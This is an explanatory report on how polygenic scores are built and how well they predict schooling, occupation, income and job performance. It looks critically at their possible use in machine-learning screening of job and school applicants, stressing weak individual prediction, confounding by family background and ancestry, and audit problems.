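# Polygenic scores and machine learning in hiring and education screening

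## What a polygenic score is and how it could enter a selection decision

A polygenic score combines many small differences in a person's DNA into a single number used to predict a trait, such as height, the risk of a disease or years of schooling. Plant and animal breeders have long used similar predictors. The idea of building one for humans from genome-wide data dates from 2007, and geneticists first built and tested one in 2009, for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, according to Becker, Burik and colleagues (2021), in *Resource Profile and User Guide of the Polygenic Index Repository*. Many researchers prefer the name "polygenic index" because "score" can sound like a judgment of a person.

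Schools, universities and employers also make predictions when they rank applicants on grades, tests, essays and interviews. Some use a screening model, which is a statistical or machine-learning model that ranks or filters people. A polygenic score for schooling could be one of its inputs. A model could also pick up genetic information from inputs that don't come from DNA tests.

### From DNA variants to a weighted sum

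At most positions in the genome everybody carries the same chemical letter. A single nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP (pronounced "snip"), is a position where people commonly differ. Most SNPs come in two versions. A person inherits one copy of each chromosome from each parent, and so carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of whichever version researchers choose to count.

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests millions of these variants, one by one, for association with a trait. For each variant, researchers regress the trait (y) on the number of copies each person carries (x). The slope, β = cov(x, y) / var(x), is the average difference in the trait associated with one extra copy. The regression usually also includes age, sex and principal components, which are numerical summaries of ancestry. The principal components reduce bias from population stratification, in which groups differ in both DNA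 frequencies and environment. This bias can make a variant look predictive when it is not a cause.

*Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families* (Okbay, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the largest such study of education, with about 3 million people. Its slopes are tiny. The study's plain-language companion, *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Benjamin, Laibson and colleagues), gives a median of 1.4 weeks of schooling per copy among the 3,952 variants that passed the significance test, and a maximum of about 3.5 weeks. The slopes are associations, so a variant can have one because it sits beside a causal variant on the chromosome, or because it is more common in families that can offer their children more.

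The polygenic score of person i is the sum of that person's counts, each multiplied by its weight:

score_i = β₁x_i1 + β₂x_i2 + … + β_p x_ip

Here x_ij is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) that person i carries at variant j, β_j is the variant's weight, and p is the number of variants, which ranges from a few dozen to several million. Suppose a score uses only four variants, with invented weights measured in weeks of schooling, and two applicants, Ines and Tom, have given DNA samples.

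| Variant | Weight per copy | Ines: copies | Ines: contribution | Tom: copies | Tom: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.0 | 2 | +6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +1.5 | 1 | +1.5 | 2 | +3.0 |
| 3 | −2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2.0 |
| 4 | +1.0 | 1 | +1.0 | 2 | +2.0 |
| Raw score | | | 8.5 | | 3.0 |

A raw score of 8.5 has no meaning without a reference group, so an analyst subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation. If the counted version makes up half of the copies at every variant in the reference group, the mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 2.85, treating the variants as independent. Ines is then 1.75 standard deviations above average and Tom is 0.18 below. In a second reference group, the counted version makes up 70 percent of copies at variant 1, 20 percent at variant 3 and still half at the others. The mean rises to 5.9 and the standard deviation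 falls to about 2.59, so the same DNA now puts Ines 1.0 standard deviations above average and Tom 1.1 below.

A person's percentile on a polygenic score can depend heavily on the reference group. *Empirical evaluation of analytic validity of polygenic scores* (Lin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a height score that put one person at the 1st percentile of a Dutch reference group and the 16th percentile of an Australian one, although both groups had European ancestry. Height was the extreme case, since the Dutch are unusually tall, partly for genetic reasons. Across 115 traits, the average shift was about 4 percentiles. Repeating the laboratory step changed the result far less. When the researchers genotyped the same person 64 times on similar chips, the height percentile moved by a third of a point.

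### Where the weights come from

Using the raw GWAS slopes would cause two problems. First, neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, a correlation called linkage disequilibrium, so a single causal variant also produces slopes at the variants around it, and a plain sum would count its effect many times. Second, there are millions of slopes, and a good part of each estimate is noise.

Clumping and thresholding is the older remedy. *A guide to computing and implementing polygenic scores in developmental research* (Allegrini, Baldwin and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the standard method until recently. In each neighbourhood of the genome, the analyst keeps the variant with the strongest statistical evidence and drops those that correlate with it. The analyst then discards every remaining variant whose p-value is above a chosen cut-off and sums the rest, weighting each by its original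 slope. The usual cut-off for declaring a discovery is 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million independent tests, but it is generally too strict for prediction. The 3,952 significant education variants account for about 8 percent of the differences between people in schooling. A score from about a million variants accounts for about 13 percent, because the weaker variants add more signal than noise.

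The best cut-off is not known in advance, and research teams choose differently. Dawson (2026), in *Associations of genetic variants for educational success with risk and time preferences*, used an education score with no cut-off. The main analysis in *Genetic associations with education have increased and are patterned by socioeconomic context* kept only variants with p-values below 5 × 10⁻⁵, because education GWASs may also pick up environmental effects.

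Bayesian methods keep more of the variants and shrink their weights instead. They assume how large true effects tend to be and pull the GWAS slopes towards that assumption. In the simplest case, all true effects come from one bell curve around zero with variance σ², the variants are independent, and each slope has error variance s². The best estimate of each true effect is then the slope multiplied by σ² / (σ² + s²), so the slope is halved when the two variances are equal. LDpred2 refines this by assuming that only some fraction of variants have any effect. SBayesR draws the effects from a mixture of four distributions, all centred on zero but with different spreads. Both use a reference panel of genomes to work out which variants are correlated and divide the estimated effects among them.

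Newer methods generally predict better. In *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill*, a dyslexia score built by clumping and thresholding explained 2.4 percent of the differences in an overall measure of reading. A score built from the same GWAS with SBayesRC, a later relative of SBayesR that also uses information about what each stretch of DNA does, explained 4.1 percent. But *Evaluation of polygenic scoring methods in five biobanks* (Monti, Eick and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy varied more between biobanks than between methods.

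Changes in individuals' rank should concern a selector more than average accuracy. If a larger GWAS cut the weight of variant 1 from 3.0 to 1.0 and that of variant 3 to zero, Ines would score 4.5 and Tom 5.0, reversing their order. In *Assessing agreement between different polygenic risk scores in the UK Biobank*, Clifton, Collister and colleagues (2022) measured how often such changes occur between published scores for the same disease. The two breast cancer scores they compared separated future patients from other women almost equally well (0.638 and 0.641 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but only 35.7 percent of the women in the top 5 percent on one score were in the top 5 percent on the other.

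Those are medical scores, some of them with few variants, so the figure may not carry over to schooling. Agreement between scores depends heavily on the source study. *Benchmarking Alzheimer's disease prediction* found that scores from the same GWAS correlated above 0.90 in the best case, while scores from different GWASs correlated as weakly as 0.22. A cut-off that admits the top tenth of applicants on an education score could therefore admit different people depending on which set of weights is used.

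### How to read a claim about accuracy

Variance explained (R²) is the share of the differences between people in an outcome that a predictor accounts for. With a single predictor, R² is the square of the correlation r. Converting between the two is useful because the same result looks more impressive as r. In a sample of 624 older adults in England, Dawson found a correlation of 0.195 between the education score and actual schooling, which is an R² of 0.038, or about 4 percent.

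Even a score that explains 13 percent of the variation in an outcome is a weak predictor for one person. Its correlation with the outcome is 0.36. If both follow bell curves, the chance of correctly guessing from the score whether someone is in the top or bottom half of the outcome is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. This gives 62 percent, the figure Benjamin and colleagues also give, compared with 50 percent for a random guess. With Dawson's correlation, the chance is 56 percent.

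Selectors almost always have other information about applicants, so they need to know a polygenic score's incremental R². *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group* defines this as the increase in R² when the score is added to a regression. If grades and test results explained 30 percent of the variance in later attainment and adding a score raised this to 32 percent, the score's incremental R² would be 2 percentage points, however much it explained alone.

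All of these figures mean something only for people whose data played no part in building the predictor. Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, uses the usual held-out version:

R²(held-out) = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Both sums run over the held-out people, y is the true outcome, ŷ the prediction, and ȳ the average outcome in the training data. The value is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for a model that does only as well as predicting the training average for everyone, and negative for a model that does worse. An ordinary regression R² (with an intercept) cannot be negative on its own training data.

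Researchers testing a polygenic score can break this rule by accident in more than one way. The test sample may include people who were in the GWAS that produced the weights, or their close relatives. Becker and colleagues warn that such overlap can give highly misleading results. To use the half-million-strong UK Biobank in their GWASs and also supply scores for its members, they split it into thirds and computed each third's scores from GWASs that left that third out. An analyst can also break the rule by trying twenty p-value cut-offs on the test sample and reporting the best result. Allegrini and colleagues recommend choosing the settings on one sample and measuring accuracy on another.

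### A score as one column among others

A machine-learning model receives a polygenic score as a column in a table where each row is an applicant. Other columns might hold grades, test results and an embedding of the application essay, which is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent the text. The software treats the genetic column like any other.

Wolfram's study is the clearest worked example. It used a British cohort born in one week of 1958, whose members wrote an essay of about 250 words at age 11 on the theme "Imagine you are 25" and later gave blood for genotyping. For each child there were 33 polygenic scores, 22 variables from teachers' assessments, and more than 2,000 numbers describing the essay, 1,536 of them from the embedding. Wolfram combined them by stacking, which means training several different models and then learning how much weight to give each one's predictions.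 The steps were roughly these:

1. Split the people into ten parts and set one part aside.
2. Among the others, use lasso regression, which sets the coefficients of weak predictors to zero, to discard unhelpful columns.
3. Train a set of models on what remains: boosted decision trees, a random forest, a small neural network, a support vector machine, a linear regression, and a dummy that always predicts the average.
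4. Test each on people it was not trained on, by splitting the remaining data five ways, and find the weighted average of their predictions with the smallest squared error.
5. Apply that average to the part set aside, and repeat until every part has had its turn.

This more complex method helped with the essays, but a plain linear model did about as well with the polygenic scores. That is not very surprising, since the GWAS has already done most of the work of combining the genetic variants.

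The lasso step kept the scores for household income, educational attainment and age at first birth most consistently across the study's outcomes, which included cognitive ability and schooling. So a model meant to predict a child's ability can rely on a genetic score for income. Wolfram also deliberately left population stratification uncorrected, because correcting it might weaken prediction. That is defensible in a study of predictability, but an employer who used the same method would be ranking applicants partly on ancestry and family circumstances.

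Stacking also makes the genetic contribution harder to see because, unlike a linear regression, a weighted average of a forest, a neural network and a regression has no single coefficient for the score. The practical test is to retrain the whole system without the genetic columns and see how the held-out R² and the list of people selected change.

### Three routes into a decision

A selector might test applicants directly. This means collecting saliva or blood, reading several hundred thousand variants on a chip, inferring millions more from reference genomes, and applying a set of weights to calculate the score. Benjamin and colleagues put genotyping at roughly $30 a person in 2022, so cost is no barrier. The questions are whether the law allows the test, how well the score predicts the outcome the selector cares about (which may be job performance rather than years of schooling), and what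 it adds to the grades and tests already on file. Another question is whether the score works for applicants whose ancestry differs from that of the GWAS sample, a property researchers call portability. The selector would also have to fix the weights and the reference group in advance, because otherwise the scores of two applicants tested a year apart may not be comparable.

A selector could also get a score or a raw DNA file without collecting a sample, from a testing company, a vendor, or the applicant. Once a GWAS has produced a formula, it can be applied to anyone whose file contains the right variants, and some formulas are public. *A meta-analysis of genome-wide studies of resilience in the German population* used twelve ready-made sets of weights from an online catalogue, including one for educational attainment, to score its own participants. The same weights could be used to score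 an applicant. Becker and colleagues also publish weights, but without the data from the testing company 23andMe that make their best scores stronger.

The first questions about a score used in selection are whose DNA it came from, whether that person agreed to this use, and whether the law restricts acquiring the information as well as acting on it. If applicants may volunteer scores, those with favorable scores have the most reason to do so. A DNA file may also lack some of the variants that the formula needs. Lin and colleagues found that this hardly matters for most traits but matters a great deal for a few, and they recommend flagging any score whose available variants capture less than 98 percent of the variance that the full set would. Checking a score also requires the vendor to identify the GWAS, the weighting method and the reference group.

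In the last route, a screening model trained on essays, test results or work histories may learn genetic proxies, which are inputs or outputs that carry information about a person's DNA without being DNA data. Anything that predicts schooling well will unavoidably correlate somewhat with a genetic score that also predicts schooling. An auditor has to find out how strong the correlation is, whether it goes beyond what the job or course requires, and whether it causes a protected group the kind of harm that lawyers call disparate impact or indirect discrimination.

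An auditor can't determine any of that from the applicants' files, because they contain no genetic data. The auditor needs a separate group of people for whom both the model's inputs and genotypes are available. Such groups are rare, but *Genomic data in multiple British birth cohorts (1946–2001)* describes several, with polygenic scores already computed, and Wolfram's essay writers belong to one of them. An auditor with access could run the screening model on a cohort's records and measure how closely its output follows the members' polygenic scores. The cohort members were all born in Britain between 1946 and 2001, though, so the results might not apply to a model meant for other applicants.

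## How well the scores predict schooling, occupation, income and job performance

Of the outcomes that matter to schools and employers, polygenic scores predict education best. They predict job status less accurately, income less accurately still, and whether someone becomes an entrepreneur hardly at all. The figures in this section describe whole populations and mix the effects of a person's own DNA with the family and social influences that go with it. Nearly all of them come from people of European ancestry, so they overstate how well a score would work for many other applicants.

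### Years of schooling

The usual estimate that polygenic scores explain 12 to 16 percent of the variance in education comes from the GWAS of 3,037,499 people by Okbay and colleagues. About 2.27 million of them were 23andMe customers, 441,000 were members of UK Biobank, and the rest belonged to 69 smaller cohorts. The researchers tested the score on two American samples that were not included in the GWAS. It explained 15.8 percent of the variance in years of schooling among 5,653 members of Add Health, which has followed a national sample of adolescents into adulthood, and 12.0 percent among 10,843 members of the Health and Retirement Study, a national sample of people over 50. The average, weighted by sample size, is 13.3 percent. These figures are incremental R², the share of variance the score explains beyond sex, year of birth and ten principal components.

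The first large GWAS of education, in 2013, covered about 125,000 people and found three variants that together explained only about 0.02 percent of the differences in education between people, according to *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* (Abdellaoui, Martin and colleagues, 2025). Most of the gain in prediction since then has come from larger samples. Okbay and colleagues showed this by building a score from each successive GWAS with the same method and set of variants, then testing all the scores on the two American samples.

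| GWAS published | People | Independent significant variants | Variance in schooling explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 126,559 | 4 | 2.6% |
| 2016 | 293,723 | 74 | 5.8% |
| 2018 | 1,131,881 | 1,271 | 10.1% |
| 2022 | 3,037,499 | 3,952 | 13.3% |

(The 2013 row has four variants because it pools that study's discovery and replication samples.)

On these figures, each doubling of the sample has added 2.2 to 2.6 percentage points. If that continued, a GWAS of six million people would reach about 15 or 16 percent on the same test. The gains must eventually flatten, because common variants account for only part of the differences in schooling.

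The 2022 GWAS still seems to be the standard. Abdellaoui and colleagues gave 12 to 16 percent as the current figure in March 2025, and a study of British cohorts published in January 2026 used the same GWAS as the largest to date. But the ready-made scores available to researchers have improved. In *An Updated Polygenic Index Repository*, the education score explains about 3 percentage points more than it did in the first release, about the same gain as from 2018 to 2022 in the table.

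In Add Health, 7.3 percent of people in the lowest tenth of scores had a college degree, compared with 70.7 percent in the highest tenth. In the sample of older Americans, the rates were 6.8 and 53.0 percent. A proposal to use the score might well start with these rates because they look much more impressive than R², but they leave out the 80 percent of people in between. Even in the top tenth, 29 percent of the Add Health members and 47 percent of the older Americans had no degree.

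The prediction error shows more clearly how useful the score is for judging one applicant. With an R² of 13 percent, the standard deviation of the errors is √(1 − 0.13) = 0.93 times that of schooling. Predicting each person's schooling from the score therefore gives a typical error only 7 percent smaller than guessing the average for everybody. Okbay and colleagues conclude that the score can't meaningfully predict an individual's schooling.

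### Occupation

In the largest GWAS of occupational status, Akimova, Wolfram and colleagues (2024), in *Polygenic prediction of occupational status GWAS elucidates genetic and environmental interplay*, studied 273,157 members of UK Biobank, whose jobs fell into 353 categories. They gave each job a position on three scales that sociologists use:

- CAMSIS measures how close occupations are socially, from how often people in them marry each other.
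- SIOPS measures prestige, from surveys in which the public ranks occupations.
- ISEI combines the education and income typical of an occupation.

Their strongest method also drew on GWASs of income and education. Its scores explained 9.7 percent of the variance in CAMSIS among members of the British cohort born in 1958, and 7.5 percent among UK Biobank siblings whom the researchers had left out of the GWAS. They explained between 5.3 and 6.7 percent for the other two scales. Simpler methods explained less, with a low of 2.3 percent. A single question about the father's job predicts about as well as the best genetic score. In the 1958 cohort, the correlation between a father's occupational status when the child was 11 and the child's own status as an adult was about 0.30, which is an R² of about 9 percent.

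The occupation score is also nearly an education score. The genetic correlation between occupational status and schooling, which measures how similar the variants' effects on the two traits are, was 0.96 to 0.97. This is unsurprising, since many high-status jobs require a degree. Akimova and colleagues tested which traits might explain the link between the score and status. Cognitive ability in adolescence accounted for 33 to 51 percent of the link, depending on the person's age when status was measured. Motivation at school accounted for 8 to 11 percent and career aspirations for 7 to 11 percent. The traits they tested left between a quarter and almost half of the link unexplained.

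The same study followed the careers of 5,475 members of the 1958 cohort over 30 years. People with high scores who began in low-status jobs tended to move up, and people with low scores who began in high-status jobs tended to move down. Some of this pattern would appear with any predictor of eventual status, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem that a score can find hidden potential in junior staff. A first job is only a rough guide to where someone will end up, so people who start below the usual level for those with similar scores tend to rise towards it, and that level is higher for people with high scores. The career paths are also averages for large groups, so they are a poor guide to any one recruit.

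### Income and entrepreneurship

*Associations between common genetic variants and income* (Kweon, Burik and colleagues, 2025) is the newest large GWAS of income. It combined 32 cohorts from 12 countries, with an effective sample size of 668,288, and used four measures of income: individual, household, parental and occupational. Occupational income is the usual pay for a person's type of job. The researchers tested the resulting income score and an education score on samples from Sweden, Britain and the United States.

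| Test sample and measure of income | Income score | Education score |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, individual income | 1.3% | similar |
| Sweden, household income | 1.0% | similar |
| Sweden, occupational income | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| Britain, household income | 3.9% | 4.4% |
| Britain, occupational income | 4.7% | 6.9% |
| United States, individual income | 2.7% | 3.1% |

The education score predicted income at least as well as the income score did. When Kweon and colleagues controlled for schooling or for the education score, the income score's contribution in the British sample fell below 1 percent. An income score therefore adds very little for a selector who already has an education score.

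The Swedish figures matter more for hiring. They come from administrative registers, so they avoid errors in self-reported pay. Both scores predicted the usual pay for a person's type of job several times better than they predicted the person's actual earnings. This suggests that the scores predict the kind of job someone gets better than how well they do in it. The evidence is indirect, because individual earnings also depend on working hours, employers and time out of work.

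Better data might improve these results, but Kweon and colleagues estimate that common variants could explain at most about 10 percent of the variance in income in the Swedish and British samples. They describe their score as far too inaccurate to predict an individual's income.

Entrepreneurship is even harder to predict. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Examining the Genetics of Entrepreneurship*, Heller, Erlich and colleagues (2022) report that a score by van der Loos and colleagues captured 0.2 percent of the variance in who becomes an entrepreneur, a correlation of about 0.045. For an outcome that followed a bell curve, a correlation of that size would raise the chance of correctly guessing whether someone was in the top or bottom half from 50 to about 51 percent. Twin studies put the heritability of entrepreneurship at around 50 percent, which suggests that the score predicts poorly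 because researchers haven't found enough of the relevant variants, not because genes are irrelevant. Heller and colleagues think larger samples would help. They also warn that investors might one day ask founders for DNA tests, though the existing score would be useless for that purpose.

### Performance in a job

The studies described so far measured which jobs people held and how much those jobs, people or households earned. None compared a polygenic score with a supervisor's rating, sales figures, output or any other record of how well someone worked. Occupational status can't distinguish between people doing the same job, so a careful electrician and a careless one have the same status on all three of Akimova and colleagues' scales. An employer choosing between applicants for one position needs to predict how well each would do that job, which these scales don't measure.

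Years of schooling is a poor substitute for job performance. Schooling builds up over a decade or more and depends partly on whether the family can afford for a child to stay on, what the parents expect, and whether the child likes school. Job performance depends on the particular job, training, manager and colleagues. It is also harder to measure, because two supervisors may rate the same person differently, and this noise lowers the correlation with any predictor.

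A polygenic score's correlation with schooling implies little about its correlation with job performance. Suppose the score correlates 0.36 with schooling, and schooling correlates 0.20 with performance ratings (an invented figure). If the score were related to performance only through schooling, its correlation with ratings would be 0.36 × 0.20 = 0.07. That is an R² of 0.5 percent, and an employer using the score would guess correctly about 52 percent of the time whether someone was in the better half of performers. The score might also be related to performance in other ways, for example through reasoning ability, so the correlation could be higher or lower. The first two correlations allow any value between −0.84 and 0.99, so only a direct study can show how well the score predicts performance. Anyone who proposes a score for hiring should have to produce such a study, with performance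 measured in a comparable job.

A more specific score does not necessarily predict better. In *A genetic common factor underlying self-reported math ability*, Giannelis, Willoughby and colleagues (2025) used data on more than 400,000 people to look for variants linked to mathematical ability apart from general intelligence. This ability had a genetic correlation of 0.38 with working as a programmer or software engineer. But when the researchers tested a score built from these results on 2,641 people aged 13 to 21, it explained only 0.39 percent of the variance in an arithmetic test and essentially none in reading or spelling. A score that included general intelligence should do better on arithmetic, and the test was elementary. Still, a genetic correlation of 0.38 between two traits does not guarantee that a score can predict either of them.

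### Choosing from a pool that is already selected

Most of the accuracy figures above come from samples that cover a wider range of people than employers and universities usually choose from. Their applicants have usually passed exams, earned a qualification, or decided that they had a chance. This narrows the differences between them and lowers the correlation between a score and the outcome, an effect called restriction of range.

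If the score and the outcome both follow bell curves, and the pool contains only people from one part of the outcome's range, the correlation within the pool is:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation in the whole population, and u is the standard deviation of the outcome in the pool divided by its standard deviation in the population. If r is 0.36 between the score and schooling, R² is 13 percent. Among people in the top half for schooling, u is 0.60, and the correlation falls to 0.23, or an R² of 5 percent. Among those in the top fifth, u is 0.47, and the correlation falls to 0.18, or an R² of 3 percent. The score is measured just as accurately in these groups, but their schooling varies less, so there is less variation for the score to predict.

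The formula applies to a pool selected on the outcome itself. An employer who shortlists on grades or degrees selects on something related to both the score and the later outcome, which usually lowers the correlation too. The size of the drop depends on how closely the shortlisting criteria are related to the score and the outcome.

Real data show a similar drop. *Schools as Moderators of Genetic Associations with Life Course Attainments* (Trejo, Belsky and colleagues, 2018) compared Add Health with the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, where most members had to finish high school to be eligible. An education score one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.31 standard deviations more schooling in Add Health and 0.24 in Wisconsin, or roughly 10 percent and 6 percent of the variance. Restriction of range may not explain the whole gap, because the Wisconsin members, who left high school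 in 1957, are also much older. Okbay and colleagues considered restriction of range serious enough to leave the Wisconsin sample out when they tested how well their score predicted schooling.

*Beyond years of schooling* used Norwegian data to test how well the education score predicted who, among people who had reached one stage of education, went on to the next. It measured this with Tjur's R², which compares the predicted chances of people who went on with those of people who stopped. This was about 0.03 for finishing high school, 0.05 for going from high school to a bachelor's degree, 0.03 for going from a bachelor's to a master's, and below 0.01 for going from a master's to a PhD. People who went on had higher average scores at every stage, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Selection at earlier stages is probably only part of the reason for the low PhD figure, because Tjur's R²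 also tends to be low when few people go on. Either way, the score hardly separates those who will go on to a PhD from those who won't, so it would be of little use to a committee choosing doctoral students.

Restriction of range can also make a score look worse than it is. If an employer tests a score only on its current staff, the result will usually understate how well the score works among all applicants, because the staff have already been through the hiring process. Psychologists often correct for this by running a formula like the one above in reverse. The correction is reasonable if it estimates accuracy among the people the score will rank. If the applicants are all graduates, a vendor who corrects to the general population is quoting an accuracy that the employer will not get.

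### Birth cohort, country and age

Many participants in the big GWASs went to school decades ago, and applicants are likely to be younger. How well the results apply to applicants depends on how much the link between score and schooling changes from one generation to the next.

*Genetic associations with education have increased and are patterned by socioeconomic context* compares three British cohorts, born in 1946, 1958 and 1970. Its preferred score, which keeps only variants with strong statistical evidence, explained 3.5 percent of the variance in schooling in the first cohort, 4.8 percent in the second and 5.1 percent in the third. A score that uses many more variants and predicts better showed no steady rise, explaining 10.7, 11.7 and 10.4 percent. The choice of score affected the variance explained more than the cohort did. Measures of the family's social and economic position in childhood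 explained 10 to 16 percent.

The slope shows a more consistent pattern. A strict score one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.44 more years of education in the 1946 cohort, 0.49 in the 1958 cohort and 0.67 in the 1970 cohort. The broader score also had its largest slope in the 1970 cohort. The slope can grow without R² growing if schooling also becomes more varied. The standard deviation of schooling rose from 2.25 years in the 1958 cohort to 3.02 in the 1970 cohort.

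These averages conceal large differences by social class. Among people whose parents were in the lowest occupational class, a higher score was associated with almost no extra schooling. Someone at the 99th percentile of the score whose parents had only basic education had the same predicted schooling as someone at the 1st percentile whose parents had degrees. A university using the score to find talent in poor families would be relying on it for the group in which it was least strongly linked to past schooling.

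The genetic correlation between schooling and occupational income also varies by country. In Kweon and colleagues' data, it was 0.95 overall but 0.69 in Norway, where a degree brings a smaller financial reward than in any other OECD country. A score's accuracy therefore depends partly on what a society rewards, which can change after researchers have set its weights.

The link between children's polygenic scores for education and their IQ strengthens slightly with age. Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026), in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, studied 6,495 children from the Bristol area who took IQ tests at ages 4, 8 and 16. The link strengthened by 0.033 standard deviations per ten years of age (95 percent confidence interval 0.020 to 0.047), or about 0.04 between ages 4 and 16.

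The data are weakest for the youngest children. Dolan (2026) points out in *The link between genes and kids' IQ shifts as they grow up* that only 701 of the children had taken the test at age 4. The researchers estimated the other 5,794 scores from the children's other tests and records, and in a check on known scores the estimates correlated only 0.61 with the real ones. The increase for the education score also appeared in the analysis without estimated scores, so it is probably real. Its size is less certain, because estimating four-year-olds' scores partly from their later results could make the ages look more alike than they are.

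Another British study, *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'*, found a much larger change. The researchers combined the education score with one for intelligence and followed twins from age 2 to 26. At age 4, children one standard deviation higher on the combined score averaged 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations higher on cognitive tests, and the score explained less than 1 percent of the variance. By age 25 the difference was 0.35 standard deviations, and the score explained 12 percent of the variance. The combined score also explained up to 16 percent of the variance in school achievement at age 16.

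How well a polygenic score predicts an outcome depends on the age at which the outcome is measured. A score from a newborn's DNA predicts exam results at 16 exactly as well as a score from a sample taken at 16, which is the best argument for using scores early, before a child has any grades. But early scores are hard to check, because the outcomes they predict best come years later. A primary school that admitted pupils partly on their scores would see little relationship between the scores and pupils' performance in their first years, and would have to wait a decade or so to find out whether the scores were useful.

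## How much of the prediction is a person's own DNA, and for whom it fails

An education score explains 12 to 16 percent of the variance in schooling, but only part of that comes from the effects of each person's own DNA. The rest comes from the families and populations people belong to, so the score ranks applicants partly on their parents' circumstances. It also predicts much less well for people unlike those in the GWAS used to build it.

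### Four sources of the association

Most people think of the prediction as coming from direct genetic effects. A variant changes something in the person who carries it, such as how easily they concentrate, and this affects how long they stay in school.

Parents' DNA can also affect a child through the home, which geneticists call an indirect genetic effect, or genetic nurture. A mother with many variants linked to more schooling is more likely to have a degree, a good income and high expectations of her children. Her child inherits half of her DNA, so a child with a high score is also more likely to grow up in that kind of home.

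Assortative mating is the tendency of people to have children with partners like themselves. A child of two highly educated parents tends to inherit schooling-linked variants from both, so biologically unconnected variants on different chromosomes occur together more often. Because a GWAS tests each variant separately, its estimate for each includes some of the effects of the others. *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* (Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula for the GWAS slope after many generations of assortative mating, β = δ / (1 − r), where δ is the direct effect and r is the correlation between the two partners' genetic values for the trait. If r is 0.2, the slope is 25 percent larger than the direct effect.

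Okbay and colleagues compared the partners in about 2,400 British couples. Their years of schooling correlated at 0.43. If people had matched on schooling alone, partners' polygenic scores for education should have correlated at about 0.03, but the actual correlation was 0.175. Adjusting for schooling and ancestry lowered it only to 0.09. Partners must therefore resemble each other in something else that the score tracks, possibly social class or where they lived when they met.

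The last source is population stratification. *How to interpret associations between polygenic scores, environmental risks, and phenotypes* gives the classic example of a GWAS of eating with chopsticks in a sample of two ancestries. The GWAS would pick out every variant more common among the chopstick users, though none affects how people eat. Even with principal components in the regression, a GWAS can fail to account for finer patterns left by centuries of migration within a region.

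### How families separate the sources

At each position in the genome, a parent passes on one of two copies at random. Siblings have the same parents and ancestry, and usually the same home, but they inherit different combinations of these copies. If the sibling with the higher polygenic score tends to stay in school longer, the parents' income can't be the reason.

Researchers can also add the parents' scores to the regression:

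schooling = δ × child's score + a × father's score + b × mother's score + error

Here δ is the direct effect of the child's score, and a and b are the coefficients on the parents' scores. If partners pair up at random, a child's score correlates 0.5 with each parent's, so a regression that omits the parents' scores gives the child's score a coefficient of δ + (a + b)/2. Okbay and colleagues call this the population effect, and it is the relevant one when a selector ranks unrelated people.

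A related method uses the half of the parents' DNA that the child did not inherit, which cannot act through the child's own body. *Intergenerational effects of parental educational attainment on parenting and childhood educational outcomes* reports that Kong and colleagues, using Icelandic data, found that a score from this half was 30 percent as strongly associated with the child's education as the child's own score.

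Assortative mating and stratification also contribute to that 30 percent, so it does not measure the effect of parenting alone. A later study by Nivard and colleagues, which *Social Background Effects on Educational Outcomes* reviews, found that the part arising within the nuclear family was small and not statistically significant. Most of the association arose in the wider family, which suggests advantages built up over several generations.

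One weakness of these methods is that they usually assume one sibling's DNA does not affect another's outcomes, as *Indirect genetic effects of siblings* points out. Okbay and colleagues cite evidence that such effects are small.

### What remains for schooling and occupation

Okbay and colleagues combined data on about 53,000 people who had a genotyped sibling and about 3,500 who had both parents genotyped. The education score's direct effect on schooling was 55.6 percent of its population effect. The table shows that this ratio was unusual. Each row is for a score predicting its own trait. The last row comes from Akimova and colleagues, who found that the coefficients of their occupational status scores fell by 54 to 57 percent in comparisons between UK Biobank siblings.

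| Trait | Direct effect ÷ population effect | Share of the explained variance due to the direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.96 | 93% |
| Height | 0.91 | 83% |
| Cognitive performance | 0.82 | 68% |
| Years of schooling | 0.56 | 31% |
| Occupational status | 0.43–0.46 | 18–21% |

The last column is the square of the one before it. When the score and the outcome both have a standard deviation of 1, R² is the square of the coefficient, so halving the coefficient divides R² by four. Suppose a score explains 12 percent of the variance in schooling:

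1. The coefficient is √0.12 = 0.346.
2. Half of that is 0.173.
3. The square of 0.173 is 0.03, or 3 percent.

With the exact ratio of 0.556, the result is 3.7 percent. For a score that explains 16 percent, the same calculation gives 4.9 percent. For occupational status, the 7.5 percent that the best score explained among UK Biobank siblings falls to about 1.5 percent.

Reports of these results often confuse the coefficient with the variance. Abdellaoui and colleagues write that family resources and assortative mating account for about half of the 12 to 16 percent, which would leave 6 to 8 percent. Okbay and colleagues calculate that 4 to 5 percent remains.

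Most of the other 69 percent of the explained variance is overlap between the direct effect and other sources, so it can't be called purely environmental either. If the population effect is set to 1, the direct part is 0.556 and everything else is 0.444. Squaring the sum gives 0.31 for the direct part alone, 0.20 for the other sources alone and 0.49 for the overlap. The overlap exists because people with favorable variants also tend to have favorable backgrounds, and no calculation can assign it to one or the other.

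After accounting for family, polygenic scores keep more of their association with exam results than with years of schooling. *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits* studied 1,095 children and both their parents. Children whose score was one standard deviation higher had achievement at age 16 that was 0.340 standard deviations higher on average. Controlling for the parents' scores reduced this to 0.223, which lowered the variance explained from about 12 percent to about 5 percent. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a score for a blood marker of inflammation, which parents should affect much less through the home. Its coefficient fell by only 12 percent.

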